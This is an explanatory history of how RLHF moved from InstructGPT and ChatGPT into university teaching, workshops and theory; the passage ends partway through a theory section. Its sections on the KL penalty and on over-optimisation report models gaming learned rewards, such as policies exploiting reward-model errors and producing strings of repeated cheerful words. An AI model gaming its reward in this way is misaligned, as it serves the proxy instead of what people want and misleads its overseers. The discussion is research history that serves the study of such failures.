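# How RLHF became an academic subject after InstructGPT and ChatGPT

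## What InstructGPT and ChatGPT did, and what the method assumed (2022)

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare answers the model has written, a second network learns to predict their choices and scores each answer, and further training pushes the model towards answers with high scores. OpenAI used the method for InstructGPT in March 2022 and for ChatGPT that November, and it then became the standard way to turn a language model into an assistant. Company laboratories worked out how to apply the method to language models. From 2023, universities taught it, held workshops on it, proved theorems about it and criticised it. Much of that work tested assumptions the laboratories had made in order to get a system running.

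Without such training, a language model only continues text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues that introduced InstructGPT, gives an example. When asked what a list in a short program was for, OpenAI's GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options, as if the question came from an exam. InstructGPT explained what the list did, though not quite correctly. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) on a web page, which is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

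### The three steps

Labellers, whom OpenAI paid to write and compare answers, first wrote good responses to a set of prompts. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations, adjusting its weights so that the demonstrated responses became more probable. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) had already pointed out two weaknesses of this kind of imitation: it does not distinguish between an invented fact and an unlucky choice of synonym, and it trains a model to reproduce poor demonstrations as well as good ones.

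Next came comparisons. Labellers saw between four and nine answers to the same prompt and ranked them. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, a ranking of nine yields thirty-six. The researchers used the pairs to fit a reward model, a language model with its last layer replaced so that it puts out a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. Getting from people's choices to numbers takes an assumption about people. OpenAI used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, in which the chance that someone prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

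P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training looks for the scores that make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. It does so by minimising a loss, averaged over all the pairs, in which A now stands for whichever answer the labeller preferred:

loss = −log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Suppose the reward model gives one answer 2.0 and another 1.0. The difference is 1.0, and σ(1.0) is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a person prefers the first answer. If the labeller preferred the first answer, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the labeller preferred the second, the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.31, and training pushes the two scores together or reverses them. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction. Because only the difference between scores matters, the researchers had to choose a zero point, which they set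 so that the labellers' own demonstrations scored zero on average.

In the last step the reward model takes the labellers' place. The model in training, which reinforcement learning calls the policy (a rule that gives each possible answer a probability), receives a prompt and writes an answer. The reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. PPO maximises the average, over prompts and answers, of

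r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the fine-tuned model gave it before reinforcement learning began. The subtracted term is the KL penalty. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and equals the average of the logarithm in that term. The penalty is scaled by β, which InstructGPT set to 0.02. If training doubled the probability of every token in a 100-token answer, the logarithm would be about 69 and the penalty about 1.4, so the answer would need a score 1.4 points higher to offset it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a book, still gives this objective and the usual reason for the penalty, which is that a policy that maximises the learned score alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

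None of these parts was new in 2022. Academics had worked on preference-based reinforcement learning since about 2011, mostly on small problems. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied the idea to deep neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of one-to-two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better clip. About an hour of this taught the robot to do a backflip. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to text with GPT-2. Stiennon and colleagues then trained models to summarise Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size trained by imitation. InstructGPT used the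 same method, under the name RLHF, which some academics later disputed, and extended it from summaries to whatever OpenAI's customers typed.

### InstructGPT's experiment

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. It screened candidates on how closely they agreed with its researchers about which passages were sensitive and how to rank answers, and on how well they answered delicate prompts. It also asked which cultural groups' sensitive speech they felt able to recognise. The soft cut-offs were 75% agreement with the researchers and six out of seven for the written answers. Of the 19 labellers who returned a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35. Labellers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and a separate group who took no screening test and produced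 no training data agreed on 77.3%.

The amount of data was small next to the web-scale text behind GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues give these counts of training prompts:

| Step | Prompts | Written by labellers | Sent by customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 |

Each reward-model prompt came with a ranking of several answers, which gave about ten times as many pairs of answers as prompts. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for the largest model together took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

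Labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, the result that made the paper famous. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. The unscreened labellers had much the same preferences. On tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, InstructGPT invented information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). It also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when prompted to be respectful. On two tests of social bias, InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3.

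The famous comparison measures what labellers liked on the kinds of prompts OpenAI's customers sent. Those prompts came mostly from people already using an early InstructGPT, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, though labellers still preferred InstructGPT on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. Their preference does not mean that the small model had become more capable in general. Reinforcement learning lowered scores on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation, a loss the researchers called an "alignment tax", and they recovered much of it by mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training.

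### What OpenAI disclosed about ChatGPT

OpenAI described ChatGPT in an announcement instead of a research paper. OpenAI (2022) wrote that it had used the same methods as InstructGPT "with slight differences in the data collection setup". It started with a model from the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training in early 2022. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant with help from model-written suggestions. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, which it had rewritten as dialogue. For the reward model, trainers ranked alternative versions of a message from their conversations with the chatbot. OpenAI then ran PPO and repeated the process several times.

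When it announced ChatGPT, OpenAI did not disclose how many trainers it used, how it chose them, how often they agreed, or how large the datasets and model were. Anyone outside the company who wanted to study how people's judgements had shaped ChatGPT therefore had to study InstructGPT and trust that the differences were as slight as OpenAI said. OpenAI was more open about ChatGPT's faults. It said that reinforcement learning had "no source of truth" to train against, so ChatGPT could write plausible nonsense, and it attributed the chatbot's long-windedness partly to trainers who preferred longer answers that looked more thorough.

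### Five working assumptions

Some of what the method needed to be true was on record before anyone built an assistant with it. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda from Google's laboratory DeepMind, stated two assumptions outright: "We can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy", and, for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". They added that success was not guaranteed and that nobody should take the agenda for a plan that achieves alignment. Other assumptions sat in formulas and hiring procedures. Spelled out, there are five:

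1. A person's comparisons reveal a stable score.
2. One score function can serve everyone, and disagreement is noise.
3. Judging an answer is easier than producing it, and labellers judge well enough.
4. A reward model is accurate enough to optimise if a KL penalty holds the policy close to its starting point.
5. Reinforcement learning on a learned reward is the way to use the data.

The laboratories' own researchers had doubts about all of these assumptions well before a 32-author critique published a full list of limitations in July 2023.

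The stable score goes back to Christiano and colleagues, who treated reward as a "latent factor explaining the human's judgments" and used the Bradley–Terry formula to estimate it. The formula requires a person's preferences to be consistent. If someone prefers A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, each gap in score is 1.0 and the gap between A and C is 2.0, so that person must prefer A to C 88% of the time. No set of scores can represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Christiano and colleagues loosened the formula by assuming that one choice in ten is random, since people make mistakes at a steady rate however obvious the better option is. InstructGPT's loss doesn't include this allowance. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning, warned that human irrationality of unknown type and degree could lead to poor estimates of what people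 prefer.

The best evidence for this assumption came from Anthropic, a rival laboratory. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) checked whether reward models' predicted probabilities matched people's choices. They matched very well for models trained only on helpfulness, but accuracy fell when both answers in a pair scored highly, and a policy late in training produces mostly such answers. A good match across a pool of workers is also weak evidence that any single worker has a stable score. When Ziegler and colleagues asked for absolute ratings from 1 to 10, the ratings drifted as labellers got used to the changing model, which is one reason the team asked for comparisons instead.

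The laboratories knew they had weaker grounds for using one score function for everybody. Ziegler and colleagues put "noise" in quotation marks when they discussed disagreement, and wrote that collecting more labels and averaging them might help but would not resolve all the difficulties of an ambiguous task. The researchers themselves agreed with one another only about 60% of the time when choosing among four texts, where guessing gives 25%. InstructGPT nevertheless fitted one reward model to everybody's rankings, and for cost reasons most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each, so the data could not be used to find where people disagreed.

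In one relevant test, Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four, and predicted the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 72.4% for labellers whose choices were in the training data. The small drop suggests that the labellers had similar preferences, but OpenAI had selected them partly for agreeing with its researchers. Stiennon and colleagues had trained their labellers to agree with them, and the labellers did so 77% of the time. Anthropic let its crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and they agreed with its researchers about 63% of the time. Hiring and training probably account for some of the agreement in the OpenAI papers.

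The InstructGPT paper has a section on whose preferences the model follows, and it is franker than much later writing about "human values". The model follows the paid labellers, who were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia; the researchers, who wrote the instructions and settled borderline cases in a shared chat room; and OpenAI's customers, whose prompts set the topics. Those customers came off a waiting list that had started with OpenAI employees and their networks. Ouyang and colleagues thought it impossible to satisfy everyone's preferences at once. They doubted that the average preference was the right target when people disagreed, and gave the example of text that affects a minority group, where that group's labellers might deserve more weight. As one remedy, they suggested a model that different groups could condition on their own preferences. In 2018, Leike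 and colleagues had limited themselves to one agent and one user, and declared the question of whose preferences to follow outside their scope. The laboratories used a single score because it was convenient for engineering, and nobody there defended it as fair.

The idea that judging is easier than doing is intuitive. Anyone can recognise a backflip, but few people could make a simulated robot do one by controlling its joints. Leike and colleagues named yes-or-no questions as an exception, because checking the answer is as hard as finding it, but argued that judging becomes easier again if the user also asks for an explanation. Even when judging is easier, hired labellers may not do it well enough, and their early record was poor. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, and labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, although it had mostly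 learned to copy whole sentences. They liked summaries that were just the first three sentences of the post even better. The labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying, and they could work quickly by checking mainly whether sentences had been copied from the post.

OpenAI responded with closer supervision in its later projects, but some errors remained. Bai and colleagues did not expect their crowdworkers to check facts, and found that they often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. Their reward models could make similar errors. On a test question about American presidential elections, the models scored a fluent answer with subtle mistakes much higher than one that admitted ignorance. OpenAI had also told its labellers to reward humility, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was why InstructGPT hedged on simple questions. For example,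 when asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately.

A reward model trained on such people's judgements picks the same answer as a labeller only about 72% of the time, so optimising against it is risky. The KL penalty was meant to make this safe. When Ziegler and colleagues rewarded positive sentiment without the penalty, their model soon wrote strings of repeated cheerful words. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its outputs similar to those the reward model had seen in training. They also found that people preferred the summaries after light optimisation, but with more optimisation, quality fell while the predicted score kept rising. Eventually, the reward model's scores ran opposite to people's preferences. This is called over-optimisation,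 or reward hacking.

A month before ChatGPT came out, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human labels in the necessary quantity cost too much, so they let a large reward model play the part of the humans and called its scores "gold". Smaller reward models learned from 100,000 comparisons (less a tenth held back for testing) that the gold model had labelled, and policies then trained against the smaller models. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

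gold score = d(a − b log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. The score climbs at first, peaks where log d = a/b − 1, and eventually drops below where it started. Larger reward models had a smaller b and so a later and higher peak. The finding about the penalty was less comfortable. In this set-up the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the size of the penalty, so the penalty did roughly what stopping the training early would have done. Gao and colleagues cautioned that the result might be sensitive to their settings, and a stand-in model is not a person. But if it holds, the penalty limits how much harm a wrong reward model does without making the model any less wrong. How much additional human data would help was harder to pin down. Four years later *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) observed that Gao and colleagues had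 varied the number of comparisons without arriving at an explicit law for it.

The case for reinforcement learning itself rested on results from Anthropic and OpenAI. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) found that models trained on ranked preferences did much better than models trained by imitation, and often gained more from size. The following year, Bai and colleagues called feedback collection, preference modelling and RLHF training "the only essential steps". At OpenAI, labellers preferred InstructGPT to the model trained only on demonstrations 73% of the time. This is good evidence for collecting comparisons but weaker evidence for reinforcement learning, because the demonstration-only model was not trained on comparisons, so the test could not separate the value of the data from that of the algorithm.

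Ouyang and colleagues wrote that many other algorithms could use the same data, perhaps with better results. They suggested, among other options, imitating a selected part of the comparison data. They were also unsure that comparisons were the most efficient kind of feedback, since labellers could also edit answers or write criticisms of them. Ziegler and colleagues had noted in 2019 that the KL-penalised objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. They used the formula only to see how far PPO fell short of the optimum. In 2023 it became the starting point for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

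## The first lectures, tutorials and workshops (from early 2023)

On 14 February 2023, eleven weeks after ChatGPT came out, Stanford PhD student Jesse Mu taught a class how such a chatbot learns from human judgements. The class was part of CS224N, the university's course on natural language processing. *Prompting, Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Mu, 2023) presented RLHF as the most elaborate of three ways to steer a language model. The first is prompting, where a user words the request well or adds worked examples. A developer can also fine-tune the model on written instructions and answers, and then add RLHF for tasks where written answers are a poor guide.

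One of Mu's slides, which Hashimoto reused in *LLMs* at a summer school in 2024, gives the example of a story about a dog and her pet grasshopper. Such a story can be good in any number of ways, so no single version is the right answer. Another example on the slide illustrates the weakness of imitation that Stiennon and colleagues had pointed out. If the training text calls *Avatar* a fantasy TV show, training penalizes a model as much for "adventure" as for "musical", even though "musical" is the worse error.

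### What Mu taught

The mathematical part of the lecture dealt with how a score for a finished answer can change the network that wrote it. Mu took a single prompt, with p(s) for the probability that the model produces answer s and R(s) for the reward that s earns. The aim is to find the weights that maximise the average reward:

E[R(s)] = Σ p(s) R(s)

The sum runs over every possible answer, which is far too many to list. To improve the weights, a developer needs the gradient of this average (written ∇), the direction in which it rises fastest. Only p(s) depends on the weights, so the gradient is Σ R(s) ∇p(s). By the chain rule, ∇p(s) = p(s) ∇log p(s), and therefore

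∇E[R(s)] = Σ p(s) R(s) ∇log p(s) = E[R(s) ∇log p(s)]

The result is again an average over the model's own answers, so one can estimate it by having the model write some answers, scoring them and averaging. The reward doesn't have to be differentiated, so it can come from a person's opinion as well as from a formula. In Mu's example, the reward was 1 for any sentence containing the word "cat" and 0 for any other. The update is then equivalent to ordinary training on the sentences that contain it.

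On the slides, a good summary of an earthquake report scores 8.0 and a poor one 1.2. Because both scores are positive, the simple rule pushes the model towards both summaries, but more strongly towards the good one. When a student asked about normalisation, Mu answered that developers shift the trained reward model's scores so that they average zero. If these were the only two summaries, the average would be 4.6 and the shifted scores 3.4 and −3.4, so the rule would push the model away from the poor summary. Mu described PPO as a fancier version of the same idea. Asked why people used this family of methods and no other, Mu said that the design space was "very underexplored" and that plenty of easy progress remained to be made.

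Another student asked what happens when people disagree about which answer is better. Mu conceded that there is no ground truth unless one asks a whole group, and hoped that "in the limit with enough data, this kind of noise washes out". Mu was assuming, with some doubt, that disagreement is noise. More data reduces random error, but if two groups of people want different things, more data from both only gives a more precise average of the two.

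Mu was more critical of the method elsewhere in the lecture. Mu said it was naive to think that one number could capture all human preferences, and that a model of those preferences was even less reliable. Mu suggested that chatbots might invent facts because labellers reward answers that sound authoritative, and showed the class OpenAI's over-optimisation curve. The lecture also included a joke from Twitter that ranks prompting as the worst way to align an AI, fine-tuning on instructions as the second worst and RLHF as the third worst.

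Some of the students' questions had no public answer. Mu said companies like OpenAI were sharing "less and less details" about training. OpenAI had described the kinds of prompts behind InstructGPT but had not released the data, and its blog post on ChatGPT had two paragraphs on the method. Mu did not know what computing set-up the best RLHF systems used, but guessed that many copies of the model wrote answers in parallel. Mu also could not say whether reinforcement learning would work without fine-tuning first, since OpenAI seemed always to have assumed that the fine-tuning was necessary. The course relied on an older paper that gave more detail. Stanford's schedule listed the 2020 summarization study by Stiennon and colleagues as the only suggested reading on human feedback, and did not include InstructGPT.

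### Courses before and after ChatGPT

CS224N probably had no such lecture a year earlier. In *Introduction and Word Vectors*, Manning (2022) opened the 2022 course by listing the methods it would teach, from word vectors through recurrent networks to transformers. The list ended with "etc." and did not mention human feedback. One reason is that the InstructGPT paper appeared in March 2022, when the winter course was nearly over.

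A course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst allows a better comparison, since it ran until May. *CS 685, Spring 2022* (2022) assigned Google's paper on its PaLM model, then about a month old, but none of its listed lectures or readings concerned RLHF. A year later, *CS 685, Spring 2023* (2023) had a week on "aligning large language models to human preferences", with the InstructGPT paper as reading.

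The earliest of these classes came before ChatGPT. In Danqi Chen's graduate seminar on large language models at Princeton, two students lectured on the InstructGPT paper on 14 November 2022, with OpenAI's earlier papers on summaries and on GPT-2 as further reading. The seminar's session on AI alignment, with two of Anthropic's papers, was on 30 November, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. At Yale, students in another seminar presented instruction tuning on the same day as Mu's lecture, and Yale NLP (2023) lists the InstructGPT paper as a main reading. Specialists were already teaching RLHF as one research topic among many. After ChatGPT it moved into general courses, whose lecturers needed material quickly.

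### The ICML tutorial

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences, offered a tutorial on RLHF in Honolulu on 24 July 2023. The speakers were Nathan Lambert of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, and Dmitry Ustalov of Toloka, a data-labelling company. Neither came from a university or from a laboratory that had developed the method. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert and Ustalov, 2023) allotted 45 minutes each to the algorithms and to the people who supply the judgements, whereas Mu had treated labelling mainly as an expense.

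Lambert introduced the subject by asking how you would write a loss function for what is funny, what is ethical, or what is safe. The answer on his slide was "Don't encode it, model it!" He then showed the conference audience the two assumptions that Leike and colleagues had stated in 2018, presenting them as part of the method's history.

The slides also show that reward models match people's choices on only 65–75% of comparisons held back for testing, where guessing would give 50%. InstructGPT's reward model, at about 72%, was typical. Lambert advised going through the comparisons only once in training, because reward models overfit easily (they memorise their examples and do worse on new ones).

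His other much-repeated figures are for the cost of evaluation. Asking people to choose between two models' answers costs about $5 per comparison, while asking a strong model such as GPT-4 costs less than one cent. A test with 1,000 comparisons would therefore cost about $5,000 with people and under $10 with a model, a difference that can decide whether a university group runs the experiment at all. These are unsourced round numbers from a slide, and prices vary with the task. Lambert also warned that a model judge can favour an answer because of its position in the pair, and that results from both kinds of judge are hard to reproduce.

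Ustalov's half covered data labelling. He said the main difficulty is getting annotators to understand the task the way the researcher does. His example was the question "Is this cat white?", which is easy to answer for a plainly white cat but harder when the picture shows a cat that is only arguably white, several cats, a different animal, or nothing because the image failed to load. Researchers address this by writing instructions that explain what counts as a white cat and what to do in odd cases. Several annotators then label each item, and a statistical procedure combines their answers into a more reliable one.

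This works for cats because the researcher can decide what "white" means and everyone else can follow. It's less clear that it works for Lambert's opening questions. A researcher who defines "ethical" and trains annotators until they agree gets consistent labels, but the labels reflect the researcher's view. In the tutorial, as in the InstructGPT project, disagreement was treated mostly as a quality-control problem.

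Ustalov also showed two contrasting recent claims. Zhou and colleagues claimed that language models have already learned everything and need only be shown the right format, while Meta's Llama 2 paper, then six days old, claimed that RLHF fundamentally drives such models' writing ability. The speakers listed further open questions: which reinforcement-learning algorithm to use, how results change with scale (most results had come from reward models with more than 50 billion parameters), and how to get good data.

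### How the slides spread

Lecturers usually credit slides that they borrow, so some of this material can be traced from one university to the next. In spring 2023, a Georgia Tech lecture that introduced RLHF through reinforcement learning used Mu's slides, with the line "Slide Credit: Jesse Mu". The 2025 version of the lecture has the same slides and credit. At the University of Southern California, Yogatama and Mu (2023) used an 80-slide deck in *CSCI567 Machine Learning* on 6 October 2023. Within the previous eight months, Mu had told students how little the companies disclosed and had then joined one of them, Anthropic, which the deck gives as Mu's affiliation.

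Hashimoto's 2024 summer-school slides reused the derivation of the gradient, the earthquake summaries, the reward model, the KL penalty and the list of limitations, all labelled "Slide from CS224n". Hashimoto added controlled comparisons in which simple baselines, such as sampling several answers and keeping the best, also did well. Another new slide showed that RLHF makes answers longer and more likely to contain lists, and a third introduced DPO. The slides still looked much the same after a year, although Mu had predicted that they might look completely different the next time round. They also kept the closing remark that RLHF was "still a very underexplored and fast-moving area".

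In December 2022 Lambert and several co-authors published an illustrated explainer of RLHF on the Hugging Face blog. *Learning from Human Feedback*, Yang's lecture for a Stanford course on human-centred language processing, credits both that explainer and Mu's slides. Little was on record about ChatGPT, and the lecture's slide on it includes two items marked "rumor", that OpenAI had spent about ten times as much on human annotation and that it had modified the training. Yang also added questions that the borrowed material did not cover, about who gives the feedback, whose values it represents and what part culture plays.

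The ICML tutorial was still in use in 2026. *LLM Alignment* (Qi, 2026), a set of slides for a University of Virginia course, includes many pages from Lambert's technical half of the tutorial, beginning with the questions about what is funny, ethical and safe. These pages still have the footer "RLHF at ICML2023". Qi followed them with DPO and verifiable rewards, where an automatic check replaces human judgement. Lambert's "future directions" are now called "recent directions", although nothing on the list is later than 2023, and a date added for ChatGPT is two years too early.

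Borrowed slides made it easy to teach a new subject, and they spread criticism of RLHF along with the method. Hashimoto and Yang both reproduce Mu's warning that human preferences are unreliable and that chatbots are rewarded for sounding authoritative whether or not they are right. But borrowing also meant that many students met the same three-step account, built around OpenAI's experiments. Brown's University of Utah slides, *Large Language Models and RL from Human Feedback*, take a different approach. They start with robots that imitate people, move on to inverse reinforcement learning (working out someone's goal from their behaviour), and then introduce comparisons for tasks that nobody can demonstrate. These examples can't show how common any version was, because there are only a handful of them and credits cover only the borrowing that lecturers acknowledge.

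### The 2023 workshop on preferences

Four days after the tutorial, the same conference hosted a workshop whose organisers had a different history to tell. They were Viktor Bengs of LMU Munich, Robert Busa-Fekete and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh of Google, Branislav Kveton of Amazon and Aadirupa Saha of Apple. Their title, "The Many Facets of Preference-Based Learning", used the older academic term. Bengs (2023), in *Call for Paper*, granted that the recent successes had captured people's imagination, but wrote that the core ideas had been "percolating through our communities for a long time". The call named eighteen of these communities:

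- collaborative filtering, recommender systems and search engine optimisation
- econometrics and assortment selection, and marketing and revenue management
- game theory, social choice theory, fairness and ranking aggregation
- preference elicitation, explainability, and learning from human and AI feedback
- reinforcement learning, robotics and control theory
- dueling and preference-based bandits, convex optimisation and multi-objective optimisation

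Most of these fields have had to work out what people want from the choices they make. An online shop records which product a customer picks from a page, and a search engine records which results a user clicks and which they skip. Social choice theorists study how to turn many voters' rankings into one decision. In a dueling bandit problem, a program repeatedly picks two options, is told only which one won, and has to find the best option without wasting too many rounds on poor ones. Two of the eight invited speakers, Yisong Yue and Thorsten Joachims, had helped found the study of dueling bandits more than ten years earlier, with search engines in mind. The others included Vincent Conitzer, who works on game theory and social choice, and Dorsa Sadigh, who works on robots that learn from people.

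The organisers' claim is hard to dispute where it concerns learning from comparisons. The formula in InstructGPT's reward model dates from 1952, and economists and statisticians had used it and its relatives for decades. Mu called the formula a classic. He credited the idea of training a model to stand in for a human judge to W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, who proposed it in 2008 in a system called TAMER. But this experience with comparisons had not led any of these communities to build an assistant like ChatGPT. That took large pretrained language models and the money to train them, which the laboratories had.

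The workshop's site, ICML's *The Many Facets of Preference-based Learning* (2023), states two aims: to bring the communities together and to connect theory with practical systems. The programme suggests that the first aim had some success. In *The Many Facets of Preference-Based Learning*, Saha, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues list 41 groups of authors besides the invited speakers. Knox and Stone were in one group, the voting theorist Edith Elkind was in another, and Craig Boutilier, known for work on eliciting preferences, was in a third. Several groups brought theorems about learning from comparisons. The team behind DPO also took part, including Christopher Manning, who had taught CS224N in 2022.

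### One field or two?

Bengs and three colleagues also tried to define the field in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng et al., 2023). The survey uses the laboratories' term more broadly, applying RLHF to any approach in which human feedback defines the objective of a reinforcement-learning agent. The agent may be a chatbot, a robot or a program that plays games. The survey focuses mainly on control tasks such as robotics and game playing, and treats language models as one application.

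The survey traces RLHF to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011. Eyke Hüllermeier, another of the survey's authors, belonged to one of those groups. Mu and Lambert began the story with TAMER, which the survey describes as an earlier and more direct approach because it treats a person's feedback as an estimate of how good an action is. The survey concentrates on methods that first infer an objective from the feedback. According to the survey, the label RLHF came later, in papers from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2021 and 2022, and at first meant the same thing as the older term. The best evidence is the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, which later authors cite as the founding work of RLHF but which calls its own method preference-based reinforcement learning.

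To separate the terms, Kaufmann and colleagues set out which kinds of feedback each one covers. Their table includes a third term, semi-supervised reinforcement learning, for agents that receive feedback on only some of their experiences:

| Feedback | Preference-based | Semi-supervised | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two stretches of behaviour | yes | no | yes |
| Ranking of several stretches of behaviour | yes | no | yes |
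| Preference between states | yes | no | yes |
| Preference between actions | yes | no | yes |
| Verdict of good or bad | no | yes | yes |
| Numerical score | no | yes | yes |
| Correction of the behaviour | no | no | yes |
| Advice on what to do | no | no | yes |
| Implicit feedback | no | no | yes |
| Comments in ordinary language | no | no | yes |

In Kaufmann and colleagues' table, RLHF has a "yes" in every row, so it contains both of the other fields. InstructGPT made the term RLHF famous, but its reward model learned only from labellers' rankings, which the older term, preference-based reinforcement learning, also covers. Kaufmann and colleagues wrote that researchers don't agree on the definitions and that the table is their own reading of how people mostly use the words. Some authors, for instance, restrict the older term to methods that learn behaviour directly from preferences,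 without a reward model.

The survey also covers less than its definition allows. It concentrates on methods that train a reward model, treat human feedback as the only source of truth about the goal, and collect that feedback while the agent is learning. It excludes learning purely from demonstrations, which leaves out the first of InstructGPT's three steps.

Training language models was arguably new enough to deserve its own name. A simulated robot makes a long series of decisions, each of which changes its next situation. A chatbot's developers usually treat a whole answer as one decision with one reward, which makes the task a bandit problem, and Kaufmann and colleagues devote a section to this framing. Christiano's robot also had to learn its movements from scratch, whereas InstructGPT could already write fluent English, and the KL penalty was there to preserve what it had already learned.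 A backflip is a fairly definite goal that one person can judge, but "be helpful" covers whatever millions of users might ask, and a company has to choose whose judgement counts.

These differences change policy training a good deal, so an algorithm that suits robots may be needlessly complicated for chatbots. But they hardly affect the step that turns comparisons into scores, where InstructGPT used the same formula as Christiano and colleagues. The older literature applies directly to that step, and a newcomer who searches only for "RLHF" will miss much of it. The wide definition is more useful for finding earlier work, even if it makes the laboratories' own contributions less clear.

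### Later workshops and the growth of the subject

Workshops soon adopted the laboratories' terms. ICML's 2024 programme included "Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment", a workshop on how to describe the people who give the feedback. NeurIPS, another of the field's main conferences, devoted a workshop that year to pluralistic alignment, the study of how a system can serve people whose values differ. Mu had treated disagreement as noise, with some unease, and the 2023 call had listed social choice theory last of its eighteen fields.

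In under four years, RLHF went from a topic in an advanced seminar to one in an introductory class. In November 2022, Princeton taught it to graduate students who had already taken courses in machine learning and language processing. By 2025, the opening slides of CS224N (Stanford, 2025) listed "post-training (RLHF)" among the key methods that every student should learn. The lecture plan for the 2026 course, in Yang's *Post-training* (2026), allotted 25 minutes to DPO and 20 to RLHF. That summer, the University of Washington's introductory AI course included a lecture on the subject, Weichert's *RLHF, Alignment* (2026).

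Syllabuses are weak evidence of research, and these come from a few American universities that put their teaching online. They also don't show whether students trained a model with human feedback or only saw the diagram. Counting conference papers with "RLHF" in the title would measure research more directly, but the dispute over names would make the count incomplete. It would miss the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, the InstructGPT paper and the DPO paper, which are among the works that did most to shape the subject but don't have the abbreviation in their titles.

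## Theorists rework the method: is reinforcement learning needed, and does a reward exist? (from 2023)

In 2023, theorists began to prove theorems about the procedure behind InstructGPT, and some presented their results at that summer's workshop on preferences. They concentrated on two of the laboratories' assumptions: that a person's comparisons reveal a stable score, and that reinforcement learning on a learned reward is the right way to use those comparisons. Researchers at Berkeley and Princeton worked out when a score learned from comparisons leads to good behaviour. A group at Stanford showed how to train a model without reinforcement learning, and a team at Google DeepMind developed a method that doesn't rely on a score.

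### How a well-fitted reward can mislead

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, studied a simplified version of InstructGPT. All three worked at the University of California, Berkeley. They assumed that every answer has a true score of the form

r(x, y) = θ₁φ₁(x, y) + θ₂φ₂(x, y) + … + θ_d φ_d(x, y)

The φs are d known features of the prompt and answer, and the θs are unknown weights. In a language model, the features would be the output of the layers below the last one. Zhu and colleagues kept the features fixed, whereas OpenAI continued to adjust them. Zhu and colleagues also assumed that people choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, and that the comparisons were collected in advance.

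Fitting the weights in the same way as InstructGPT's reward model is called maximum likelihood. With n comparisons, the error in the weights is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

C √[(d + log(1/δ)) / n]

where C is a constant. Four times as many comparisons halve this bound, so the usual procedure does find the right reward in the end. But the formula counts errors only in directions that the comparisons cover. If labellers never compare a long answer with a short one, the bound doesn't limit the error in the weight on length.

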